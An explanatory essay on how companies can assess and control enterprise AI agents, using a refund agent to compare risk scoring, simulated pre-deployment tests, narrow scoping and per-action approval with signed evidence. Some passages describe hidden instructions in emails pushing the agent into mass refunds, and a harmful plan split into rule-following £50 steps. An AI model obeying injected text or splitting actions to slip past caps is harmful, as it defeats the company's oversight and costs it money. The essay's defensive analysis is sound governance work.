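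The refund agent's risk tier could depend on who scores it. An agent that issues refunds seems to have "full transaction execution authority", which scores a 3. But in Liu and colleagues' example, an agent that handles payments and claims scores 1 for authority, the same as a tool that only reads or advises, and is rated medium-risk. A team that copied the example could avoid the high-tier controls, which include outside validation and possibly approval by the company's board. Teams would be tempted to do this because board approval would be excessive for £50 refunds.

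The example scores don't come from real systems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people may interpret the scale differently, but they report no test of how often two people put the same agent in the same tier. A company could run that test in a week by having two people score each of 30 existing agents.

### Simulated tests before launch

A good questionnaire score doesn't show that an agent works as described. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose that an agent should pass simulated cases before it gets access to live systems. The company first records the agent's permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules, legal duties and level of autonomy. Software then turns each regulation into at least two cases, one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should reject a violation. The software also adds attacks,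 such as hidden instructions, and cases close to any numerical limit, such as requests to the refund agent for £49.99 and £50.01.

The agent then receives a certificate marked approved, conditional or rejected. More autonomous agents face more tests and a higher pass mark. Each certificate covers one version of the agent, so a new version needs its own certificate.

Tuan and Sanyal tested part of this design in a pilot covering financial technology, banking, insurance and health care. They generated 1,800 test cases and compared them with 125 legal requirements. Cases built from a structured description of an industry's rules covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for cases built around invented types of user. The rule-based cases also covered more than cases produced by prompting a language model directly, but that difference could be due to chance. Even the best method left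 more than half of the requirements untested, so an agent could earn a certificate without being tested on many of its legal duties.

They also describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank for links to money laundering. They ran it in shadow mode, alongside the bank's real process, and it handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. The simulated tests then showed that the cause was a setting that removed the accents from Vietnamese names. This is a single example from the people who designed the method, but it is a good one because a reviewer reading a form would almost certainly have missed that setting.

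If the refund agent passes 300 varied cases without a mistake, its true error rate on similar cases could still be about 1%. At 10,000 emails a month, that would mean 100 mistakes a month.

### What assessors can't list in advance

Forms, scores and simulated tests work best when someone can predict what the agent will do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that this is difficult because an agent based on a language model chooses its steps while it works, using the information it has at the time, and instructions written in advance can't fully constrain it. Even if an assessor lists fifty tasks for a general-purpose office agent, staff may give it a task that isn't on the list by the end of the week.

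In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's general-purpose chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without specifying the departure point or travel class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. Both agents stay within their permissions, so an assessor who checked only permissions would find nothing wrong.

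Assessors may not need to predict everything an agent will do if they can limit the damage. If the payment system caps a refund agent at £50 per order and £1,000 a day, the company knows the most it can lose in refunds each day, whatever the emails it receives contain. But the cap doesn't help a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses.

Another reply is to limit what each agent can do. Companies that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly gave their customer-facing agents narrow tasks and strict safeguards. Assessors can test a narrow agent much more thoroughly, but the company gives up some of the flexibility that makes agents useful. This trade-off probably suits a refund agent better than an office assistant, whose value comes from handling unexpected requests.

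A narrow agent's surroundings can still change. The refund team may correctly declare that its agent deals only with human customers, but a year later many of those customers may use their own agents to write complaints and negotiate. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can then have the wrong controls, because its agent now interacts with agents it doesn't govern. An automatic trigger based on permissions would not start a new review, because none of the company's own settings would have changed.

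### Approving actions instead of agents

If nobody can assess everything an agent might do, a company could check the agent's most consequential actions one at a time. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes rules for this like those for prescribing controlled drugs, where a doctor needs evidence from several independent sources.

Suppose the refund agent is about to refund an order. It sends a request to a central program, which returns a unique code and a list of the evidence it needs. The payment system confirms that the customer paid, and the warehouse system confirms that the goods came back. Each system signs its statement with a digital key that the agent doesn't have. The statements include the code and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse them for another refund. The central program checks the signatures, applies fixed rules, issues or refuses the refund,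 and records the decision in a log that reveals any later tampering.

Hidden text in an email could still cause the agent to request a refund for every order on an account, but the central program would reject the requests because the warehouse would have no record of the returns. If the payment system accepted refunds only from that program, the check would also cover teams that had bypassed the declaration form. An undeclared agent could still leak customer data but could not pay out money.

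Salfeld-Nebgen has published working code, with examples from software deployment and medical prescribing, but no measurements of how many harmful actions the method stops or how much delay it adds. Gathering several statements for each action takes time and engineering work, and Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that this may be too much for routine operations. A retailer might reasonably skip the checks for a £5 refund.

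Someone still has to decide which actions need evidence, which is a smaller version of the sorting problem. If the company requires evidence for refunds but forgets store credit, the agent can give away credit without any check. The central program can also accept false statements, because it verifies who signed a statement but not whether it is true. If a warehouse worker scans the wrong parcel, the system will confirm a return that never happened.

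Salfeld-Nebgen also warns that a harmful plan can consist of steps that each follow the rules. An agent limited to £50 per refund could pay out £200 in four refunds on the same order, unless the rules also cap the total.
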